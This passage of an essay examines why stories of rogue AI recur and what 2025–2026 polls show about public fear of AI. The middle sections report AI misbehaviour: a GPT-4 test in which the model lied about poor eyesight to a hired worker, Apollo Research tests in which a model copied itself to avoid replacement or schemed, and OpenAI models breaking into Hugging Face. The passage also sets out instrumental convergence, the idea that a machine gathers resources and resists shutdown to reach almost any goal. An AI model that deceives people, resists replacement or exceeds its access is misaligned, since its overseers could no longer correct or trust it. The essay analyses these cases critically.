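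One way to test whether these stories displace a fear of other people onto machines is to replace the machines with people and see whether the plot still works. *R.U.R.* works almost unchanged with enslaved workers who outnumber their owners. The future war in *The Terminator* works with a foreign army, and the Borg could be any empire that absorbs the people it conquers. *Colossus* is harder to convert, because the computer's power depends on watching and calculating faster than any human servant could. Campbell's series of machines that build cleverer machines makes no sense with people, since no worker can build a cleverer worker overnight. So displaced fear explains the revolt much better than it explains the intelligence explosion.

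The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks the machine stands for the corporation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell summarises his argument in the April 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* A big company has the single goal of increasing shareholder value, and it can wreck the world in pursuing it. Chiang wrote in *The New Yorker* that capitalism will "do whatever it takes to prevent us from turning it off".

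If Chiang is right about companies, his argument supports the forecast, because the single-minded pursuit of a goal already happens outside fiction. A company is an artificial thing with a purpose, and it can go on harming people even when nobody who works there wants it to. But its employees can resign, strike or talk to a journalist, so a company is probably easier to stop than a machine that needs no staff.

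*Orga is not Mecha*, a paper in the journal *Apocalyptica*, offers the most psychological version. It proposes that people in the AI industry cannot acknowledge their responsibility for the damage the industry does to society and the environment, so they unconsciously fear autonomous machines instead. The paper also describes how film and research shaped each other. Stanley Kubrick consulted computer scientists while making *2001*, and the film then influenced their field. By the 1980s he was developing *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* as a dark fairy tale in which a corporation clings to the myth that it can bring a machine to life.

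An unconscious motive is hard to check, because a researcher who denies having it is doing what the theory predicts. The theory also doesn't fit the dates very well, because Good and Vinge expected superhuman machines when AI research used hardly any electricity and had done little damage to feel guilty about.

### What a story needs

A simpler explanation is that stories need conflict, and a strong enemy creates more of it than a weak one. A rogue machine is especially convenient for a screenwriter because it never gets tired, no country complains about being portrayed as the villain, and the audience can enjoy its destruction without guilt.

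The needs of drama also explain some otherwise puzzling details. In *Domination*, Butterick asks why an intelligent machine would build an army of mechanical humanoids when it could attack people by simpler methods that need fewer resources. He calls the assumption that it would do so the "Skynet fallacy". Humanoids suit film-makers because actors can play them.

The plot recurs partly because people see minds in almost anything. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. They asked 34 of them to write down what happened, and all but one described the shapes as living creatures with motives. Language strengthens the effect. Mitchell points out in Quanta Magazine that nobody expects Sora, a video generator, to resist being switched off or to seize resources for its next video. She thinks people suspect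 chatbots of such things because chatbots talk.

Her comparison could also support the opposite worry. If people notice danger only in machines that talk, they may pay too little attention to a silent program that moves money or aims weapons.

These explanations account for the plot better than the religious one does, and with fewer assumptions about anyone's unconscious. They also imply that writers would invent frightening machines whether or not such machines could exist, so neither side can use the plot's popularity as evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

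### Dangers with charisma

The sociologist Max Weber used the word "charisma" for the quality of leaders whose followers believe they have exceptional or even supernatural powers. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) applies the word to dangers. It draws a comparison with conservation, where the public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and much less about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. Among the ways humanity might end, Skynet attracts concern as the tiger does, while climate change, which in rich countries has seemed to consist mainly of bad weather and bumpy flights, is more like the mole-rat.

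Agar and Vilaça adopt the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a finite pool of worry, so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. If she is right, fearing Skynet leaves people less worried about dangers that are duller and perhaps more urgent.

The most useful part of their paper is its distinction between two causes of a change in worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the danger. An extrinsic cause changes how much people worry without giving them such evidence. Their example is *The Last of Us*, a television series in which a mutated Cordyceps fungus infects people and brings down civilisation. After it came out, people asked whether this could happen, and a science magazine explained that no fungus of this kind invades mammals, fish or amphibians. A careful paper documenting infections in mice would be an intrinsic cause, but a good drama is an extrinsic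 one, so it does not justify the extra worry.

Agar and Vilaça plausibly guess that ChatGPT's abilities gave people an intrinsic reason to worry a bit more about superintelligence, and that Skynet's charisma accounts for some of the rest. But they also say that people tend to overestimate the danger, which they cannot know without estimating how large it is, and they admit they have not done that. Suppose the right amount of worry is 10 on some scale, and the evidence has moved the public to 4. If a film then moves people to 7, their worry is closer to the right amount, even though the film is a bad reason for the change.

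They accept this reasoning for climate change. They write that a film with attractive actors could raise concern to a level that better fits the threat, even if it contained no new evidence. A referee reminded them of *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), which raised the profile of climate disasters by depicting a sudden ice age that scientists do not take seriously. *The Terminator* might have done the same for AI, and ruling that out would require the estimate that their paper omits.

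Their arguments about the danger itself are less convincing. They note that a language model is unlikely to find America's nuclear launch codes on Reddit or Wikipedia. This is a fair answer to the plot of *Terminator 2*, but not to the worry about an indifferent machine. They also suggest that superintelligence may conflict with the laws of physics. But the human brain is a physical object, and it would be a strange coincidence if nothing more intelligent were physically possible. AI systems have improved a great deal since they wrote. By their definition, this is an intrinsic reason to take the forecast more seriously, although it concerns what machines can do, not whether they will be hostile.

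Agar and Vilaça's remedy is "imagination insurance". An insurer covering a holiday lists everything that could go wrong, from lost luggage to kidnapping, before setting the price. They want people from many cultures to draw up a similar list for humanity before anyone decides how much to worry about each danger. Agar got the idea partly from a visit to Tonga in 2019, where people discussed their future in a way he had never encountered at a university. The proposal is sensible, and the list would still include superintelligence.

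### Who gains from the fear

Noema's essay on superintelligence argues that the story survives because it is useful to the people who build AI. It turns them into humanity's "reluctant guardians", and it makes ordinary questions about profit look petty, since a company may be creating the last invention anyone will need. It also distracts from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is monitored by an algorithm. The essay observes that forecasters have kept human-level AI about 5 to 20 years away, close enough to attract investment and distant enough to put off any reckoning. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, likewise describes an industry that follows the slogan "fake it 'till you make it" and exploits the legacy of science fiction.

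A Quanta Magazine essay gives the example of a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences in 2024. In his account, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, failed a visual puzzle designed to keep out robots and hired a human through an odd-jobs website to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. According to the transcripts, the researchers who ran the test had told the model to hire somebody on that site and had given it an account, a false name and a credit card. They also helped when it lost track of the task. OpenAI's published report left out these instructions, and the essay suggests that this was because a frightening story is the best advertising.

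The essay is right that Harari's version misleads, but the episode is still of some interest, because the essay never suggests that anyone told the model to invent the bad eyesight. The group that ran the test also supplied the transcripts, which would have been careless if it meant to fool the public.

Advertising is a weak general explanation for warnings about AI, because Butler, Good, Vinge and the early Yudkowsky gave theirs when they had no AI product to sell. Many of the people building AI have also argued against the fear. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the method by which machines learn from rewards, has said that AI might displace us and that "we should not resist succession". A Facebook researcher told the BBC that uncontrollable,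 all-powerful AI is "not going to happen". *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman, some of the richest people in the industry, all say they like Banks's *Culture* novels, in which the machines are kind.

Ridicule of the plot can help the industry as much as fear of it. Butterick quotes an American congressman who justified light regulation by saying that AI could do real harm but would not produce "an army of evil robots". So commercial interest may explain which story a company tells in a given year, but it does not explain where the plot came from. Noema's essay itself says its proposals for democratic control of AI do not depend on whether superintelligence arrives.

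### When an origin counts against an idea

*Orga is not Mecha* calls the fear of superintelligent machines irrational, "given that fiction is not science". Defenders of the forecast answer that even if all these explanations for the plot's recurrence are correct, the source of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Philosophers call the mistake of thinking otherwise the genetic fallacy. For example, H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and anyone who dismissed them because they came from science fiction would have been wrong. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year, and later said that he understood what it would mean because he had read Wells.

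But an origin sometimes does matter, and a small calculation shows when. Suppose that someone gives a 5% chance to the claim that superhuman AI would be a catastrophe. A respected engineer then warns that it would. If such an engineer would give the warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not, the listener's estimate should rise to

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%.

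Now the listener learns that the engineer grew up on *The Terminator* and would have given the same warning whether or not it was true. The warning carries no information, so the estimate should go back to 5%. It should not fall lower, because an unreliable warning is not evidence of safety. The same applies to a warning that comes from self-interest or religious longing.

The calculation also shows that exposing the origin of a claim does not weaken an argument for it that people can check. If the engineer gives the listener such an argument, the engineer's reliability no longer matters. The forecast of an intelligence explosion lies between testimony and proof. People can examine Good's four steps for themselves, but they still have to judge how likely some of the premises are, and most rely on experts for that.

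Critics can also ask where the listener's starting estimate of 5% came from. If it came from films, it needs correcting too. Defenders of the forecast have thought about this problem for longer than most of their critics.

### Fictional evidence and good stories

In 2007 Yudkowsky complained that when he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half immediately mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called their mistake generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating an event in a story as if it were an observation about the world. People say "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" in the tone they might use for something that had happened in a medieval city. They do this, he wrote, even though nobody thinks such films are prophecies, and audiences did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the day Skynet was supposed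 to attack.

Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, somebody cited a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* who has the most advanced technology in the book but does not seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realised that he was arguing about the abilities of a fictional character.

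Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that a story has to commit to one outcome, while a forecaster can give one outcome a 60% chance and another 40%. Each detail a novelist adds makes a scene more vivid and less likely to come true. Yudkowsky measures this in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Twenty bits would narrow a million possibilities to about one. He supposes that a future as specific as *The Matrix* would take 100 bits to pick out, which makes it one possibility among about 10³⁰. Ninety-eight bits would still leave four candidates. Almost all the evidence is needed just to narrow the possibilities to a few, and someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step.

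The test applies to the forecasters as well. The paperclip factories would fail it as badly as *The Matrix* if anyone meant them literally. The general forecast does better because it includes no specific robots, weapons or dates, but it still requires four things to be true. Engineers must be able to build a mind far beyond ours, it must pursue its goals single-mindedly, those goals must conflict with ours, and people must fail to correct it in time. If each step has a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is only about 24%.

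Bostrom had described a related problem in 2002, which he called good-story bias. If people learn what is plausible from films and novels, they will overestimate the probability of whatever makes a good story. He suggested that films rarely show humanity going extinct suddenly, without warning and with nothing to replace it, because this would be dull to watch, though it might be much more probable than an invasion that heroes defeat. He advised believing less in exciting possibilities and more in boring ones, and thought this correction might increase the estimated total probability of existential risks.

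Correcting for good-story bias might raise the probability of extinction by AI, but how much depends on how the belief is reassigned. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a robot uprising that people defeat, 1% to sudden extinction by AI and 89% to no disaster. Halving the first figure to correct for the bias leaves five percentage points to reassign. If they go to the other two outcomes in proportion to their existing probabilities, extinction rises only to about 1.06%. If half of them go to extinction, it rises to 3.5%. The bias could also lead people to underrate the chance that AI turns out to be an ordinary technology and nothing terrible happens, since that makes an even duller story than sudden extinction, which Bostrom presents as the boring outcome that people overlook.

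Outsiders noticed that believers in the singularity had begun to disown science fiction. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a post on a blog that often argued with them, relayed a reader's remark that the "latest gambit" of the hard-core futurists was to dismiss science fiction as irrational. The remark was partly fair, since Vinge's stories had influenced Yudkowsky. But a person can become interested in a subject through a novel without using the novel as evidence about it.

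### An argument that needs no villain

Defenders of the forecast say that the argument of Good, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only an indifferent machine that is very good at finding ways to achieve a goal. Staying switched on, gaining resources and preventing people from interfering help with almost any goal, so the machine has a reason to do all three even if nobody asked it to and it has no feelings about them. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. If the machine is more capable than people and its goal differs from what they want, its goal will prevail.

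Some criticism misses this argument. Grba sees no reason why software would make domination its "ultimate purpose", but in Bostrom's version domination is only a means to another goal. The writer Kevin Kelly questions the machine's competence instead, saying that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. *Book Review*, a discussion of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), gives the obvious answer that a machine could exceed people in every dimension that matters.

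A Quanta Magazine essay offers a more serious challenge. It examines a July 2025 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, described a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers were going to replace it. He said that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". The essay traces the story to tests by Apollo Research, which instructed the model to pursue its goal at all costs because "nothing else matters" and gave it emails explaining the planned replacement and how it might copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic report, then argued more generally that any intelligent agent able to set itself smaller goals will see that it needs to survive.

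Mitchell replies that people don't behave like this. If you ask someone for a cup of coffee, they don't try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that a living cell has to keep rebuilding itself out of its surroundings or it will fall apart, so what happens next matters to it. Nothing a chatbot says affects whether the chatbot continues to exist. Di Paolo thinks a machine that cared about its survival would need something like a body, whose parts depended on one another and could fail. Such a machine would be less useful, because it might suggest postponing a job that could make it overheat.

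The essay makes a good case that people have told these stories badly. An experiment in which researchers order a model to pursue one goal at all costs mainly shows how the model follows such orders. However, Apollo also reported rare cases in which models schemed after receiving a goal without the strong language. The essay's evidence does not support its broader conclusion that there is no reason to fear machines that trick or destroy people to avoid being switched off, "unless, of course, we tell them to".

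The best reply is that a machine can protect itself without caring about surviving. *highlights from the comments on AI doom*, by a blogger who had stopped believing in AI doom and heard from hundreds of readers about it, lists this among the main objections. A chess program defends its king because losing it would lose the game, and it needs no attachment to the king to do so. Di Paolo may be right about what it takes to value one's own existence, but instrumental convergence does not depend on a machine valuing its existence. Russell has long used Mitchell's own example to argue the other way, since a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

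Neither version of the coffee example shows how strong the tendency is. People who fetch coffee have many other goals and don't need much power to get it, but people who want to win a war accumulate resources and try to make sure that nobody can stop them. So the danger probably depends on how hard the task is and how the machine weighs it against everything else. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three months after the essay, fit this picture, since OpenAI said they were trying to complete a test, which requires no will to live. Mitchell had allowed for such cases, telling the magazine that AI systems with access to a bank account could have catastrophic effects even if they were only playing a role.

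### Prediction and prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished two kinds of forecast in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). A prophecy is a forecast of an event that people can do nothing to prevent, such as a typhoon. A technological prediction is a forecast of what will happen if people act in a certain way, for example that a shelter of a given design will survive the typhoon. Popper did not object to predicting the weather, but he attacked thinkers who claimed to have found laws that fix the course of human history. He argued that history depends on what people come to know, and that nobody can know in advance what people will discover.

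The philosopher Mark Silcox applies this to the singularity in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*. Many writers present the singularity as the inevitable result of the growth of knowledge or of history itself, and Popper attacked this kind of claim. But engineers would also have to build it, and technological prediction belongs to engineering. Silcox therefore places the singularity on the border between the two kinds of prediction.

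Popper's distinction between prophecy and conditional prediction is more useful for sorting these forecasts than their resemblance to the Book of Revelation. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is close to prophecy, because he derives it from a curve that he expects to continue whatever anyone decides. Good's argument is conditional, since it concerns what will follow if people build the first ultraintelligent machine. People can act on it by building the machine differently or not building it. Vinge's 1993 paper is harder to place, because he describes a danger that people would create themselves but argues that competition leaves them no way to avoid it. The popular plot is nearly always prophecy, though *Terminator 2* is a rare exception.

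Silcox also draws doubt from the event horizon: if superior minds would be beyond human understanding, people can't say much about life among them. He concludes from stories by Banks and Bruce Sterling that trying to imagine such a life requires even more scepticism about our understanding of history than Popper had. This counts equally against confident predictions of utopia and of extinction.

### Laughing at Skynet

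A resemblance to fiction can also make people take a danger less seriously. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who thinks the risk from AI is serious, said on a podcast in 2021 that films had damaged work on it. She said that people who hear about the risk imagine robots that come to loathe humanity and shoot everyone, and conclude that the idea is ridiculous. The congressman's army of evil robots is an example. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* groups the singularity with Skynet as "fantastic anxieties" and argues that the real loss will be the gradual erosion of human skills. These examples don't show how many people would have taken the forecast seriously without *The Terminator*.

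Most people who warn about AI insist that their concern is nothing like *Terminator*. The pseudonymous writer skluug argued in 2022 that this is untrue. Skynet attacks to protect itself, not out of hatred, so the film everybody cites as an example of malice is a fairly good example of instrumental convergence. Skluug thinks the experts' denial is motivated reasoning, because they know that people find the film silly and don't want to seem silly themselves. The film lacks only one important thing, a machine much cleverer than people, which would make the real danger "worse than Terminator".

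Yglesias (2022), in *The case for Terminator analogies*, agrees and recommends the film as an introduction to the subject because far more people will watch it than read Bostrom. He also likes the third film's suggestion that destroying one research programme only delays Skynet, since rival armies will keep trying to build such systems. But he concedes that people who saw the films once, 20 years ago, mainly remember Arnold Schwarzenegger with a shotgun. This is a serious problem for his advice, because the resemblance that he and skluug describe lies in a few lines of dialogue, and a listener who hears "Terminator" will think of the rest of the film.

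Skynet's motive in *The Terminator* is closer to the forecast than Eden allowed when he distinguished the malicious machines of film from the indifferent ones of serious theory. The film still isn't evidence for the forecast, because Cameron could have given Skynet any motive.

Disaster films do not always discredit the dangers they show. In an interview that skluug quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how a comet hit Jupiter, the news covered it, and the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed a few years later, in 1998. Politicians of both American parties supported a search for asteroids that might hit the Earth, and the search has since met many of its aims. The films were at least as silly as *The Terminator*, but no one doubted that comets existed, and astronomers could point to the marks one had left on Jupiter.

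## What surveys show about fear of AI and where it comes from

Most Americans were worried about AI in the autumn of 2026, but how worried they seem depends heavily on how pollsters asked. Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

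News reports added the first three groups and said that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. Without the "moderate" group, the figure is 37%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 20 and someone who puts it at 1 in 3 might well both call the risk moderate. "Almost certain" is unclear too, because people can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without expecting it to.

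The polling firm SSRS asked Americans a different question for CNN a day or two later. Kim (2026), writing for a Korean news site, gives the sample as 1,206 adults. Asked about the possibility that AI will one day surpass human intelligence, 88% were concerned and 12% were excited. Those two figures leave no room for a neutral answer, and the 88% includes people who were faintly uneasy as well as those who were terrified. Asked more generally how the rapid growth of AI makes them feel, three-quarters were more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026).

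In the same poll, 87% were concerned about the construction of more data centres, which no famous film presents as frightening. A general dislike of AI therefore probably accounts for much of both that figure and the 88% result on the singularity.

Two more pollsters asked about harm directly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. Since "could potentially" makes this a weak claim, it is a little surprising that a quarter of respondents were not concerned.

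The AI policy people prefer also depends on the options pollsters give them. When Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between pausing and continuing development, 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac's pollsters offered four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

### Fear of machines and fear of people

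Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm than about a machine that acts on its own, like the Implacable Other. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The first answer covers fears as different as fake investment schemes, cloned voices and a dictator with a drone fleet. The 33% is the closest these polls come to measuring how many people have a main fear of AI that resembles the plot, but it is a rough estimate because respondents had to choose one answer and many may fear both.

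Fear about work is at least as common as fear of losing control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told the AP-NORC Center it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders also interviewed a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota who pictures self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. The machines he imagines are unstoppable, but he fears only that they will take his job.

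Other pollsters have found the same worry about jobs. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a Bentley University and Gallup poll in which nearly eight in ten expected job losses within a decade and 6% expected gains.

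In May CBS News (2026) asked people what AI companies were trying to do. The most common answers were replacing human workers and giving themselves more power, at 78% each, although 71% also said the companies were trying to advance science and medicine. The top two answers suggest a fear of the companies, which correspond to the shareholders in Čapek's play, rather than of AI itself, which corresponds to the Robots.

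Chapman University's annual survey of American fears had similar results. In 2026, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI harming the economy ranked seventh. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, concludes that people fear AI more than a loved one's terminal diagnosis. But the ranking reflects how many people fear each thing, and a worry about politics can be widespread but mild.

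Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a public with mixed feelings about AI in daily life and conflicting views about jobs, but broadly united in its concern about the youngest generation. By the following March, more people also expected AI to do more harm than good in education.

*The Terminator* is a poor explanation for worry about wages, elections or homework.

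### What people say they learned from films

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal came closer to testing the stories themselves. For *Scary Robots*, they described their four hopes and four fears to a representative sample of just over a thousand British adults and asked how each made them feel. Apart from ease and longer life, even the hopes drew more concern than excitement. People were uneasy about machines that would fulfil their desires or give their side power over others. Many also felt they had no influence over AI's direction, and blamed companies, governments or the momentum of technology itself.

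The researchers also asked people how they would explain AI to a friend. About a quarter described robots, even though most of the AI that British people used at the time was in their phones and search engines. Film and television very probably contributed to that image, but robots also appear in news about factories, and the people who described robots did not necessarily mean hostile ones. The ratings of eight ready-made ideas also cannot show which of them people had in mind before a researcher read them out.

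In July 2019, a larger survey asked 10,005 people in eight countries where they learn about AI (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*). Respondents could name several sources. Films and television shows came third at 40%, behind social media (45%) and television reports (42%). Only 13% named using products that contain AI.

A few respondents drew their conclusions directly from fiction. One American asked whether nobody watched films or read science fiction, and added, "It ALWAYS ends badly". Yudkowsky called this mistake generalising from fictional evidence. An Australian wrote that AI could be "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)" or the start of something amazing.

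Kelley and colleagues cite two earlier American figures. In a survey by Blumberg, 58% of people said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. That figure combines fiction with news, so it is of little use here. CBS News found in 2016, years before ChatGPT was released, that about 81% of Americans had seen at least one of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

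These answers show that films are a common source of ideas about AI, but not what those ideas were. The 40% includes both people who learned about AI from *WALL-E* and people who learned about it from *The Matrix*.

### Where and among whom the plot is best known

If the plot causes the fear, fear should be more common where more people know the plot. The eight-country survey allows a crude test. Kelley's team asked people what feelings came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence", let them answer in their own words, and sorted the answers into groups. An answer could belong to more than one group.

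| Country | Worrying | Futuristic | AI will be mostly bad for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33% | 21% | 15% |
| Australia | 31% | 22% | 14% |
| France | 31% | 20% | 14% |
| United States | 30% | 19% | 17% |
| Brazil | 21% | 34% | 7% |
| South Korea | 14% | 38% | 8% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 19% | 4% |
| India | 9% | 24% | 8% |

At first sight, the survey results fit the prediction fairly well. The three English-speaking countries closest to Hollywood are near the top, and India is at the bottom. France also fits, assuming dubbed films frighten people as much as the originals do.

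South Korea is an exception. Its cinemas show the same American films, and its respondents gave the most futuristic answers, but they worried less than half as much as the French or the Americans and were the most likely to call AI useful. Kelley's team connects this with daily experience, since South Korea has more robots relative to its workforce than any other country, and respondents there often mentioned smart homes and assistants. How much people worry about AI may depend more on their familiarity with real machines than with fictional ones.

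The poorer countries also differ from the richer ones in many ways besides taste in films. The average respondent was 30 in India and 44 in the United States, and 70% of the Indian sample were men. Online panels in India and Nigeria overrepresent city dwellers, and Indian panels have a reputation among pollsters for giving answers that please. A young man in Mumbai who expects AI to bring him a better job has a good reason to be optimistic about it, regardless of the films he has seen.

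The researchers put "AI takes over" in the worrying group but, oddly, put "Skynet or Terminator" in the futuristic group, along with aliens and robots in general. Someone who answered only "Terminator" would therefore not count as worried, so the table may undercount worried people, most likely in South Korea and Brazil, which have the most futuristic answers. The last column is a partial check because it comes from a separate question with fixed answers. South Koreans look relaxed there too, although 60% of them said the outcome would depend on what happens.

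The plot explains differences in fear by age less well. Nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 29 told Bentley and Gallup that AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten adults overall, as Semafor reports. Young adults had also cooled toward AI more than other people since the year before (Gallup, 2026). If the fear lay mainly with people who saw *The Terminator* in the cinema, it should be strongest in late middle age, since anyone who saw it at 20 was 62 in 2026.

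Polls differ on how views about AI and jobs vary with age. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, Generation Z was the most pessimistic. In May, CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. Pew found no age difference in June.

None of this shows who is most afraid of a takeover. Young adults who think AI does more harm than good may be thinking of their first job, or of their own minds. In a Pew survey from September 2025, 61% of them said AI could damage their ability to think creatively. They may also know the plot, since they have had *Ex Machina* and *Black Mirror* to watch. The age figures rule out only a simple version of the claim, that the people who grew up with Skynet are the frightened ones.

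Differences in personality also complicate comparisons between people. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites research in Germany and China that linked fear of AI to neuroticism, a general tendency to worry. This tendency could also affect which films people choose. The paper also mentions a 2024 study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk in AI. That finding doesn't fit well with the idea that the public fears AI because people fill gaps in their knowledge with films such as *The Terminator*.

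Brauner and colleagues also compared the views of 1,110 members of the public with those of 119 academic AI experts. Participants rated a selection from 71 possible developments, one of them an AI that considers humans a threat. Overall, the experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public. Films may have made the public too fearful, but the experts have seen the same films, and their careers in AI may lead them to view it more favorably.

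### Old films and new fear

The dates are more informative than any of these comparisons, because decades of stories like *The Terminator* had evidently not turned Americans against the AI they expected to encounter. The film came out in 1984, and by 2016 about four in five Americans had seen it or something like it. In 2018, Gallup found that 76% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives, a figure that Kelley's team quotes.

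OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Pew found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI that December, and 52% the following August. A study of newspaper headlines, which Brauner's team cites, found that coverage of AI increased and became more negative after ChatGPT appeared. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

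The first *Mission: Impossible* film about the Entity could have added to the fear of AI, since it opened in July 2023, a few weeks before Pew's August survey. But most adults had not seen it, and it would be strange if it had a bigger effect in a month than *The Matrix* had in 20 years.

A little arithmetic shows how small the direct effect of films on the later rise must be. YouGov has asked Americans whether they are concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned went from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Suppose, generously, that everyone in the 19% who had seen no AI film in 2016 has watched one since, and that watching one makes a person 20 percentage points likelier to be concerned. That would raise concern by

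0.19 × 20 ≈ 4 percentage points.

Liberals' concern rose by 19 points, while conservatives' went from 45% to 44%. Both groups have mostly seen the same famous films, so the films cannot easily explain why only liberals became more concerned.

The news can't fully explain that either, because both groups lived through the same three years. Politics is probably part of the reason. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, 56% of Democrats trusted AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. Donald Trump then took office and championed the industry, which may have led liberals to associate AI with their political opponents.

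The events of 2026 are the most obvious alternative to fiction as an explanation for fear of AI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on American AI companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed him. Politico began polling within days of the essay, and about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean what they say, while only 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People who hear such warnings from those building AI could come to fear it without the influence of films like James Cameron's.

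Even so, the evidence that the incidents raised fear is weaker than the headlines suggest. Much of the shift toward negative views of AI came before them. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, four months before OpenAI's disclosure, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked again in September, after the break-in and the warnings, the figure was 53%. Pew's measure of concern was 52% in June 2026, the same as in August 2023.

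These may be the wrong questions for detecting the effect. An AI that escapes from a laboratory and hacks another company doesn't affect most people's daily lives, so they could fear it much more and still give Quinnipiac the same answer. To detect the effect, pollsters would need to ask specifically about AI acting on its own, using the same wording and similar samples shortly before and shortly after July.

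### How an old story could still matter

The timing is strong evidence that films alone didn't make people afraid, but much weaker evidence that films didn't prepare them to be afraid. An influence that hasn't changed for decades can still determine how people react to something new.

Suppose that 5% of people fear an AI takeover, whatever they have watched. Then news breaks that an AI has escaped. Among people who know the plot, fear rises to 40%, because they think they know what happens next. Among people who don't, it rises to 20%. If 81% of the population knows the plot, fear overall goes up to

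0.81 × 40 + 0.19 × 20 ≈ 36%.

If nobody had known the plot, the figure would have reached only 20%. In this made-up case, the films caused about half of the rise, even though nobody watched any more of them. A pollster tracking the figure monthly would see it jump right after the news and would reasonably, but wrongly, attribute the whole rise to the news.

Polls like these can't show whether the real numbers are similar, because so few Americans are unfamiliar with the plot. An experiment could at least compare how people react to the same news with and without being reminded of the story first.

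There are signs that people describe the news in the story's terms. Ortutay and Sanders introduce the AP-NORC results by calling an AI that escapes human control "once the stuff of science fiction". Quinnipiac's pollsters present their results as following warnings about "rogue AI agents", and The Express Tribune also called OpenAI's models "rogue". The word fits Skynet, which turned on its operators, better than it fits models that, on OpenAI's account, were trying to finish a test. But English speakers talked about rogue elephants and rogue traders long before rogue AI, and a reader who had never heard of Skynet would still find the break-in alarming.

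## What experiments show about stories changing beliefs

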